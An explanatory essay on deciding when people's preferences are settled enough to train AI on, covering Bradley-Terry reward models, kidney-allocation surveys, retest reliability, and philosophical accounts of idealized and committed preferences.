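# Deciding when a person's preferences are settled enough to train an AI on

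## What a settled preference is and why training depends on one

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers by asking questions or offering choices. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all do it, and it has become a way to train AI. Developers collect people's choices between two options, fit a model to them, and use that model to steer another system. This method relies on the choices reflecting preferences that last beyond the moment of choosing. A preference is settled if the person gives the same answer when asked again, gives a matching answer to an equivalent question, and keeps that answer after reconsidering. In most projects, people answer each question only once, so developers don't find out whether the preferences are settled.

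### From a choice between two patients to a score

A kidney exchange uses an algorithm to find swaps among patients who each have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Often several sets of swaps would help equally many patients, so the exchange needs a way to break the tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used judgments from members of the public. The study asked 289 online workers which of two fictional patients should get a single kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These traits give eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Every participant judged each pair once, for a total of 8,092 choices.

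In one of those choices, a participant sees two 30-year-olds who rarely drank, one healthy and one with skin cancer in remission, and picks the healthy one. The fitting step uses only which person the participant chose. It doesn't account for how long the participant hesitated or whether they would make the same choice tomorrow.

To turn wins and losses into numbers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two players. Each profile *i* gets a positive score *p*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

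$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers fixed the most popular profile at 1.000. The young light drinker with cancer scored 0.236. The predicted chance that a randomly chosen participant prefers the healthy patient to that one is therefore 1.000 / (1.000 + 0.236), or about 0.81.

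The algorithm then maximized the number of transplants and used the scores only to break ties. Even so, in simulations it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and did not recommend the weights for a real exchange.

Developers train chatbots with the same arithmetic. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method of that name, goes through the steps. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number *r* for an answer. Writing each score as $p = e^{r}$ turns the formula into

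$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

so that only the gap between the two numbers counts. In the kidney example the gap is 1.44. Training lowers a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual choice. With a gap of 1.44 in favor of the chosen answer the penalty is 0.21. Had the annotator picked the other answer it would be 1.65, and training would shrink the gap. A further round of training then pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores.

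### What the formula makes of a changed answer

Suppose that the next day the participant picks the patient with cancer instead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains the Bradley-Terry model in terms of random utility. Each option has a fixed value, to which a random amount is added at the moment of choice, and the person picks the option with the larger total. The random amounts come from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. On this reading, the participant's answer changed because the random amounts were different the second time, while the fixed values stayed the same.

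Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a working assumption that different annotators, wordings and contexts all reveal the same underlying values, so one annotation per pair is enough. If so, there is no particular reason to ask the same person again. Projects that collect more than one answer per pair tend to collect them from different people. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset of comparisons, three to five annotators judged each pair. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, report that researchers also almost always give surveys of moral preferences for AI only once.

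The figure of 0.81 fits a population in which 81% of people would always pick the healthy patient and 19% would always pick the other. It fits equally well a population in which everyone wavers and picks the healthy patient about four times in five. A participant's answers to neighboring pairs give some hints about which is true, but the direct test is to ask the same person again. Researchers who do this find that people waver. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people comparing AI answers picked the same side on only 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons.

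### Three meanings of "settled"

A statistician may call a preference settled when the model's estimate of it is precise. Course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* measure this precision with Fisher information, which is how much one answer narrows the estimate. In a simple model with one unknown number, a question whose answer has probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when both answers are equally likely. The variance of the estimate is roughly one divided by the sum of these contributions. A hundred evenly balanced questions give a sum of 25, a variance of about 0.04, and a standard error of about 0.2 on the *r* scale. The answers affect the sum only through the estimate of *p*, so it grows with every question even if the person answers by tossing a coin.

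Psychologists often call a preference settled when a person gives the same answer each time they are asked. They use the term test-retest reliability for how closely a person's answers agree when the same question is repeated. In ordinary speech, a settled view is one that a person would stand by after thinking it over. This is close to what philosophers call an idealized preference, which is the preference a person would have under better conditions, such as having full information.

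Any of these can hold while the other two fail. For example, a participant who has just read about a fatal crash caused by a drunk driver might judge 300 pairs of patients that evening with drinking uppermost in mind. The model will estimate the weight on drinking very precisely, but that weight will reflect the participant's mood. A week later, the participant might answer differently and be embarrassed by the earlier choices.

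A person might see the same pair of patients once a week for five weeks and pick the younger one every time. These consistent answers show almost nothing about how the person weighs drinking against illness, so the model's estimate of that stays uncertain. When a researcher points out that age decided every choice, the person says it shouldn't have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from AI training. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will score well on consistency, but the developer may have wanted to measure something else.

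A person can hold a preference on reflection even when their answers don't measure it reliably. Suppose a nurse has believed for ten years that time on the waiting list should take priority over almost everything else. She answers four questions after a night shift and misreads two, and the next morning her answers differ. Her four inconsistent answers give a poor estimate and a poor retest result, although her conviction hasn't changed.

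We can train an AI on a person's choices as a record of what they want only if the person would give the same answers again and stands by them. The model's error bar doesn't measure either condition. Questions about close choices are the most informative, but Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers most when the two patients scored nearly the same under their own weights. A designer who selects questions to shrink the error bar will therefore collect many of the least stable answers.

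Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who thinks two patients are equally deserving may pick either one on different days. Their answers to a repeated question can therefore change while the policy behind them stays the same. That might be harmless in a survey about snacks, but the choice matters to the two patients.

### Noise, change of mind and construction

A person's answer can change for three reasons. The first is noise, where the person misread a line, got tired or hit the wrong button, but their view stayed the same. The second is a change of mind, where the view itself changed, perhaps because the person learned something or thought harder. The third is a constructed preference, where the person had no finished ranking to report and formed a preference while answering, based on whatever the question drew attention to.

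The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this last idea in a 1995 paper on "the construction of preference", and Ghafouri and colleagues apply it to AI training data. One mechanism they describe comes from research on political opinion. People hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer from those that come to mind at that moment. If a patient description opens with the number of children, children will weigh more in the answer. A different order may bring different considerations to mind and lead to a different answer. A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no view on the question and replies to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

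Averaging a person's answers, the usual way to handle inconsistency, works properly only when the inconsistency is noise. If the person has changed their mind, an average of their old and new answers describes a position they may never have held. If their preferences are constructed, meaning they form in response to the question, the average depends on how often the researcher happened to use each wording.

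Defenders of the random-utility reading can fairly reply that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a model can learn it as such. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But they object that the same formula also counts non-attitudes as weak preferences, along with variation caused by surface wording or order, which no one wants a model to learn.

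Wu's experiment suggests how hard it is for an observer to spot these cases. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers. On 200 trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a choice reflected a preference. The result doesn't prove that the first choices were arbitrary, because the page didn't show the two answers side by side, people tend to trust a survey form, and some of the justifications still matched the original choice.

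### Stopping too early and asking for too long

Anyone collecting preferences eventually has to stop and use the answers. If they stop too early, they can record a slip or a mood in the training data as if it were a value. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the danger as aligning a system to a snapshot that misrepresents a person's longer-term commitments.

Inconsistent answers can substantially distort training labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their analysis, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those flips may come from losing people with unusual but real views, so the figure doesn't measure error alone. But it shows that a developer's decision about whose answers count as settled changes what the model learns.

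Standard checks may not catch the problem either. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% did limited harm when the affected pairs were clear-cut, but nearly destroyed the signal when they were close calls, where people waver most.

The drawbacks of asking for too long are easier to see. Lambert says good human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, with a smaller contract costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks. Comparisons also work best when the answers come from a model closely related to the one being trained, so a team that spends months rechecking them may end up with careful judgments of a model it no longer uses.

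Long runs of comparisons are also hard on respondents. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) calls them "onerous and expensive". In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, only 29 of 82 recruits gave all 600 answers requested over two weeks, and people that patient may not be typical.

Long questioning can also distort the preferences it is meant to measure. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed people through several sessions of choosing which patient should get a kidney, and found that some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, and the choices alone weren't enough to tell which. A researcher who waits for the answers to stop changing could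 therefore mistake fatigue for a settled preference.

Stopping the questions early saves the developer money and the respondents time, but leaves the people affected by the system's decisions with the risk that the preferences weren't settled. How much questioning is worthwhile depends on the decision. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate where 80–90% stability is enough, and compare such cases to wavering between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. For kidney allocation, they want researchers to ask the same people the same questions again.

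## Choosing the standard a final preference must meet

How long to keep asking depends on what standard the final answer must meet. A settled preference survives the person's own reconsideration, but people can reconsider in many ways: with more facts or fewer, calmly or while picturing a patient's family, for a minute or for a month. Someone also has to decide when to stop. Philosophers have debated these choices for decades while trying to work out what makes something good for a person. Many accept subjectivism about well-being, the view that a thing is good for someone because that person wants it, or would want it under better conditions. Developers who train a model on people's choices make a similar assumption, since those choices are the model's only target.

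The philosophers' work suggests three standards. A researcher could accept what the person prefers now, what they would prefer after learning the facts and thinking clearly, or what they have decided to stand by.

### What the person prefers now

The simplest standard is to accept whatever answer a person gives when asked. If a participant in the kidney survey picks the healthy patient, nobody gets to overrule that choice. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle finds an intuition behind all desire-based theories that the ends we use to judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. The standard is appealing because relying on present preferences looks like the safest way to respect that intuition.

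People's current preferences are an unreliable standard because people often want things they misunderstand. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want things they would enjoy, like someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, discusses the moral version of this standard, on which disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you. It objects that this makes everyone infallible, so no one has anything to gain from thinking further. Someone who collected training data on the same basis could find that a person's first answer was out of date, but never that it was mistaken.

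A defender can reply by separating ends from means. In Peter Railton's example, a dehydrated traveler named Lonnie wants a glass of milk. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, while water would help. Lonnie's belief about milk needs correcting, but his wish to feel better does not. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, accordingly gives authority to what people actually want for its own sake and uses facts only to find the means.

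This works well for Lonnie, but it's harder to apply to a survey answer. One participant may pass over the patient with skin cancer in remission because they want the kidney to last and misunderstand the prognosis. Another may simply feel that healthy people should come first. Both give the same answer, but a medical fact could change only the first participant's. So even a researcher who defers to present preferences has to find out what the person was trying to achieve.

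### What a better-informed person would prefer

Most subjectivists have gone further and looked to what people would want if they knew more. The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who ranked two pleasures by asking which one people fully acquainted with both prefer. In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt turned it into a procedure called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. A desire that survives counts as rational, whatever it is a desire for.

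Railton's 1986 version uses an imaginary advisor, A+. A+ is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings. In the passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants, if A+ were about to be back in A's actual situation.

Someone who knows everything has no use for a second medical opinion, but the real Lonnie might need one badly. If we copied the informed person's desires onto Lonnie, we would conclude that he has no reason to see a doctor. Philosophers call this error the conditional fallacy. Imagining Lonnie fully informed removes the lack of knowledge that gave him a reason to go. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) also discusses this gap between a person and their informed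 self, and Railton's formula as the way to fix the problem.

David Lewis and Michael Smith both discussed the idea in a 1989 symposium. Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* schematically defines values as exactly those things we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis lists five questions this definition leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel, Lewis requires a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. Bernard Williams, who defended a related view about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs. In Williams's example, someone who wants a gin is about to drink petrol, believing it is gin. "Informed" can therefore mean anything from having no false beliefs to knowing everything.

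Smith had a further reason for wanting a theory of this type, which *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) presents as a puzzle. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs, and making one also seems to bring some motivation to act. But motivation requires desire, and a belief about the world doesn't by itself guarantee any desire. If judging an act right means believing that we would favor it under suitable conditions, the gap between belief and desire narrows, because the belief is about our own desires. Smith, who developed this approach in *The Moral Problem* (1994), allowed that despair, illness or tiredness can break the link between judgment and motivation. A tired respondent may therefore choose against their own judgment without having changed it.

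The informed standard is appealing mainly because it allows for people being wrong about what they want without using anyone else's values to correct them. But it works only if there is a single informed version of each person.

### Whether an informed self exists and can speak for anyone

Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each argued that there may be no such thing as a fully informed advisor. Sobel later described their shared complaint as being that nobody had explained how one mind could have a perfect forecast of every option open to a person. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable. In one of its examples, an advisor who wants to compare all your possible first kisses has to know what each would be like for you. But after experiencing several, the advisor can no longer experience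 the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's 1994 argument, distinguishes between possible advisors. An advisor who only reads about a life misses what a person learns by living it. One who lives each candidate life in turn carries memories from one into the next, which causes the problem in the kisses example. Sobel also considered an advisor who forgets each life before starting another. This advisor experiences each life without memories of the others, but judges them at different times and in different states of mind, so the judgments may conflict.

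Gwern replies that the argument assumes an advisor who must never err. Without that assumption, any of these advisors might do, since every practical method of judging lives makes some mistakes. Several philosophers have similarly proposed weaker requirements. Mark Murphy pointed out that a theory could require less than full information. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives two at a time, with points to settle ties, and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being precise. Anton Tupa denied that an advisor must adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. One reader of Gwern's post suggested that if equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, we should call the two lives incomparable.

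Rosati's concern was whether the informed self could still speak for the original person. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, illustrates this by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and says the appeal is a little like happiness but impossible to explain. The ordinary Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies. By hypothesis, he would change his mind if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but it's not obvious why that should settle anything for him now.

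These objections are much weaker against a question about two kidney patients than against a question about how someone should live. People can learn the survival figures for a transplant without sampling every possible life. The objections would apply in full to an AI that advises people on careers or marriages. Researchers could also use Rosati's own proposal, which, as Sobel summarizes it, gives weight to the desires we would have under conditions that we ourselves find authoritative when sober and aware. Before the survey starts, a researcher could ask participants whether an hour with a transplant surgeon or a meeting with patients would make them trust their own judgment more, and then use the conditions they accept.

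### Why correct a preference at all

David Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* raised a more basic problem, which Sobel's 2009 article sets out and tries to answer. Subjectivists think that desires make things good, so Enoch asked why they should want to improve the desires first. Putting a fresh battery in your watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, as subjectivists think desires determine what is good, any reading would be correct and a fresh battery would be pointless.

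Enoch considered other reasons for relying on informed desires rather than actual ones. One is that informed desires give more plausible results, but many theories could be built to give the same results, so this one needs some other support. Another, which Lewis had pointed out, is that people trust their desires more once they know what the desired thing is like. Enoch replied that ordinary people think they are learning about values that exist independently of their desires, much as someone checks a working watch to learn the time. He allowed that a subjectivist can admit to revising the everyday idea of value while keeping as much of everyday practice as possible.

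Sobel thinks the best reason for relying on informed preferences is the obvious one. If I have the wrong idea of something I want, my desire is for the thing I imagine, which may be quite different from the actual thing. To find out which ice cream flavor someone likes best, a careful tester might cleanse the taster's palate between flavors, keep hunger constant and vary the order. Each step gives the taster a more accurate impression of the flavors. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, or believe that one exists apart from the taster's liking. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the theory to give familiar answers would hardly choose an informed self whose wishes nobody can work out.

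Enoch also argued that only actual desires connect a person to their good without alienating them. Sobel replies that people have desires they would rather be rid of, and that nobody feels alienated by asking locals which restaurant is good.

If we want to know what someone prefers among real options, we should make sure that the person understands those options accurately. That seems right, and it supports much of what careful survey designers already do. But it doesn't obviously justify making the person calmer, kinder or more consistent before recording the answer, because those changes do something other than improve their understanding of the options. Dorsey argues in a talk on the same dispute that subjectivism does require some idealizing, though of a different type from the one most subjectivists use.

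### When the facts are in and the person is still torn

Carlsmith suspects that the informed standard gets its appeal from cases like the petrol example, in which someone with clear goals has a false belief. The harder cases involve people whose goals conflict. He contrasts these people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a known place in its program. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the goal was still there. Humans have no such place to check, and the idealizing procedure has to produce a person's values from a tangle of habits, feelings and principles, so we can't use those values to check the procedure.

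This leads Carlsmith to three worries, about circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. The circularity appears when we ask which procedure to use. If we let the person's present attitudes decide, we treat those attitudes as infallible, and they may conflict about procedures too. If we let the person's idealized attitudes decide, we need a procedure for idealizing them. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to choose one by the best voting rule. The person's later approval of the procedure doesn't help either, because someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

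Indeterminacy is the possibility that different procedures, or the same procedure in a different order, may produce different final preferences. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would make her one too. Being fully informed seems to require reading it, but she has no neutral way to decide whether the book would teach her something or corrupt her.

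A small example shows how this can happen even when no information is missing. Suppose Nadia, a participant in a kidney survey, goes by a sensible rule. When two patients are more than 25 years apart in age, she picks the younger. Otherwise she picks the lighter drinker. She sees three patients:

| Patient | Age | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | Five drinks a day |
| Ben | 45 | Two drinks a day |
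| Carl | 65 | One drink a month |

Nadia must choose which patient gets the only kidney. She picks Ben over Ana and Carl over Ben, because each pair is close in age and the older patient drinks less. She picks Ana over Carl, because Ana is 35 years younger. Her choices go in a circle, so they don't determine who should get the kidney. Holton's lecture notes, *Identification* (2009), describe an obvious way to break such a circle, which is to decide one pair at a time and drop the loser for good.

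Suppose Nadia begins with the two patients closest in age, to compare like with like. Ana loses to Ben and drops out, Carl then beats Ben, and the ranking is Carl, Ben, Ana. Suppose instead that she begins with the widest age gap, to settle the clearest case first. Carl loses to Ana and drops out, Ben then beats Ana, and the ranking is Ben, Ana, Carl, which moves Carl from first to last. Each ranking keeps two of her three choices and reverses one, so counting the choices kept doesn't favor either ranking. She could also defend both. The first ranks patients only by how little they drink, while the second puts patients over 60 last and ranks the rest by how little they drink.

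Because each patient has one win and one loss, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50-50 odds for every pair. Nadia may give the same three answers every time, but the model's predictions would be the same as for someone with no preference.

Carlsmith partly tolerates divergence. His possible informed selves may disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. Nadia's comparisons can also give a result that doesn't depend on their order. If Dora, who is 72 and has five drinks a day, joined the candidates, she would lose to each of the others by Nadia's rule, so no order of comparison would give her the kidney. A developer could safely train on Nadia's answers about Dora.

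### Acting only where the answers converge

An AI that acts on people's idealized preferences needs a policy for the remaining cases. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed one for a future superintelligent AI. The paper starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and "extrapolating" for figuring that out.

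Under the proposal, the AI would act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act only where those extrapolated wishes converge and agree with one another. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote.

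Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when extrapolating a person's preferences. *Spread* means that the extrapolation is unpredictable or could end in several places. *Muddle* means that the person contradicts themselves, like someone who would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short for Fred, who would accept the news about box B at once, while Galaxy Joe's mirrors are extremely distant. Nadia's circular preferences are an example of muddle, and her final ranking shows spread because it depends on the order in which she compares the options.

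Where spread is large, the AI leaves people's options open and waits for them to decide instead of guessing. If the confusion grows too great, an early version of the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky also wants it to heed warnings more readily than requests. For example, if our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

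Yudkowsky's 2004 paper is a sketch, and he wrote in it that parts were already obsolete, including the rules about how much agreement an action needs. A participant in *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, pointed out that the further we extrapolate, the harder it becomes to find agreement. Someone else replied that it would be better to find what people agree on first and then extrapolate. As Nadia's case suggests, the order could change the result.

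Yudkowsky's warning about human helpers may be the most useful part for ordinary developers. He argues that people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering for someone's own good, so a helper shouldn't go beyond what the friend being helped would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. By this rule, a developer could correct Nadia's mistaken belief about a prognosis but could not choose between her two rankings for her. The comparison of Ben and Carl would stay out of the training data until she decided how to rank them.

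### Ending the checking without an arbitrary cut

If Nadia has to decide, she can't do it by asking what a better Nadia would say. Carlsmith's worry about passivity explains why. Suppose someone believes they should do whatever they would do with full information, and then they get full information. If they ask what to do, the answer is whatever they would do in exactly this position, which is what they were trying to find out. At some point a person has to choose without copying anyone. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you."

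Harry Frankfurt had worked on a related problem since the 1970s. People have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. If we treat the higher desire as the smoker's real preference, we can still ask what the smoker thinks of that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt claimed that a person can end the series "without cutting it off arbitrarily" by committing decisively to one of the desires.

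His 1987 essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness* explains this with arithmetic. Someone adds up a column of figures, then checks the total, then checks again. They could keep checking forever. At some point they accept the answer and decide to stop, because they expect every accurate review to confirm it. Their reason for stopping comes from the checking itself, rather than from an outside limit such as running out of time.

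Stopping after three passes can be reasonable. Suppose each pass has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, so a fourth pass would add very little. But independence is a strong assumption. If a smudged 7 looks like a 1, the person may misread it every time, become more confident with each check, and sensibly stop with the wrong total.

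Piper makes this kind of objection in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*. Whether a question is still open depends on the state of the matter, so nobody can close it just by deciding that it's closed. If Piper stops evaluating because she lacks "the stamina or interest" to continue, that gives no authority to the desire she happened to stop at. The same doubt applies to the participants who came to rely on fewer facts in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues.

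Frankfurt accepted that a committed person's expectations can be wrong, but he thought this meant only that commitment carries a risk, and that taking the risk can still be justified. Piper replies, elsewhere in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that a person who commits without reservation has failed to consider the risk adequately. Holton's notes suggest a middle position by asking whether someone could accept a belief and stop checking it while thinking they might someday want to reopen it. If so, a person can commit without the unqualified confidence that Piper criticizes, and can say what would make them reconsider.

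A larger difficulty is that sums have correct answers, but conflicts between desires may not. When someone sides with one desire against another, Frankfurt calls the losing desire an "outlaw". Holton notes that the comparison with checking a sum no longer fits here, and that a person who makes such decisions one pair at a time can go in circles or reach a result that depends on which pair came first. Nadia's commitment can therefore show that she has finished deciding, but not that she would have reached the same result by another route.

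That may be enough for the purpose. Defenders of commitment want a standard that belongs to the person, and a decision belongs to the person in a way that a forecast of their galaxy-sized successor doesn't. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) defends a related theory, that it is good for people to realize the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. Researchers can test whether that identification is stable.

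### What a researcher could observe

If the standard is present preference, a choice meets it when the person chose freely, read the question and pressed the button they meant to press. A different answer next month replaces the old one but doesn't show that the old one was wrong. Repeating questions still helps to catch slips and to learn how quickly the data go out of date. All three of Nadia's choices meet this standard, so the training set includes them and the circle they form.

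Nobody is fully informed, so a researcher can't observe a fully informed preference, only some steps toward one. The participant gets the relevant facts, restates them correctly, and chooses again. It helps to vary how participants learn the facts, such as by showing some of them survival figures first and others patients' stories first. If the answers agree, the preference probably doesn't depend on how the facts were presented. A person can learn a fact for the first time only once, so the researcher has to compare similar groups or use matched questions with the same person. If the answers differ depending on the presentation, the informed standard doesn't provide a label, however firmly each participant holds their view.

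Evidence of commitment takes longer to collect. The participant sees the conflict among their choices, decides which one to give up, and explains why. Experimenters have let people revise conflicting choices in this way, and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has considered what conditions should end such a process. The explanation alone is weak evidence, given how readily Wu's participants justified answers they had rejected. It would be better to check whether people then apply the decision to new cases, and whether they turn down an offer to reopen it when they are rested and will get the same pay either way. Another test is whether they can name a fact that would change their mind, and whether they do change it when they learn that fact.

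Suppose Nadia decides that patients over 60 should come last. A week later, a researcher shows her a 62-year-old who hardly drinks and a 50-year-old who drinks heavily. The rule she held before that decision favors the 62-year-old, because the two are only 12 years apart. If she picks the 50-year-old without being reminded of her decision, and doesn't regret the choice when she sees what she has done, the researcher has some evidence that she meant what she decided.

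## Asking the same question again

Before asking whether Nadia stands by her choices, a researcher needs to know whether she would make the same choice twice. In a retest, the researcher asks her the same question on another occasion, with no new information in between.

### Setting up a retest

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's questions, drawn at random from each type of content, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

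Repeating a random sample of questions measures how reliable the dataset is overall, which depends heavily on how many easy questions it contains. Boerstler and colleagues therefore repeated three kidney cases that they expected to divide people and three that they didn't. People gave their usual answer to the easy cases about 99% of the time. If the researchers had repeated only those, they would have concluded that judgments about kidneys hardly ever change. It makes sense to repeat some close calls on purpose and report them separately.

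The wait between the two answers is a compromise, because after five minutes people may just remember what they said, and after a year they may have changed their minds for good reasons. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a study of how people handle uncertainty, reports that psychologists usually wait 7–14 days. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest one to two weeks. If the question has to be repeated in the same session, they recommend at least 20 other items in between.

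People also shouldn't recognize the repeated question. Boerstler and colleagues hid their six repeated cases among 60 per session, randomly swapped which patient appeared on the left, and shuffled the order of the facts about each patient. They scored each answer by which patient the person chose, regardless of side. Some people click the same side out of habit, and someone who always clicks left would look perfectly stable if the layout never changed. With random swapping, the same person would pick each patient about half the time.

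After shuffling, a person may answer differently because of the new order rather than the passage of time. A researcher could keep the original order on some of the repeats and compare them with the shuffled ones.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small retest of this type. Eight annotators rated how similar two AI answers were overall, in form and in meaning, on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the answers swapped. They also saw two trick pairs in which both answers were identical. On the 24 repeats, annotators gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. They gave the trick pairs the top score 46 times out of 48, so they were evidently paying attention.

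Annotators agreed least with one another about meaning, yet each repeated their own ratings of meaning at least as consistently as their other ratings. Disagreement between people is therefore poor evidence that any one of them is unsure. However, these annotators were judging similarity rather than stating a preference, and they may have remembered their earlier answers because the repeated questions came only 12 items later.

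### Correcting agreement for chance

Someone who tosses a coin for both answers will match themselves half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, compares the observed agreement *A* with the agreement *C* that we would expect by chance, given how often each answer came up:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If people use two answers equally often, *C* is 0.5, so 68% agreement gives a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.36.

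Kappa can mislead when nearly everyone gives the same answer. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how well AI systems use what they know about a person's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was also 1.000 × 0.995 = 0.995, so kappa was 0. The same could happen when one person answers easy questions twice. Researchers should therefore report raw agreement next to kappa, and rely on kappa mainly for questions that people answer both ways reasonably often.

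Boerstler and colleagues used a different measure, response stability, which is the share of a person's answers that match that person's most common answer. Response instability is the remaining share. Chance affects this measure too, and it has more effect when the question is asked fewer times. Someone who answers twice by tossing a coin scores 100% when the answers match and 50% when they don't, for an average of 75%. A stability of 75% is therefore unimpressive if the researcher asked only twice. The coin tosser's average falls to about 62% with ten answers and about 59% with 20.

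### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Boerstler and colleagues ran the most thorough of these retests. In two studies, online participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The smaller study described patients by decades of life gained, child dependents, daily drinks and past serious crimes. The larger one used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Participants in the larger study saw each repeated case twice per session. The researchers excluded any session in which someone gave the kidney to a patient who would lose years of life from it. They analyzed 19 people in the smaller study and 52 in the larger.

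In one hard case, the first patient would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in working hours and weight. Participants picked the first patient 52.9% of the time, and on average each participant gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time.

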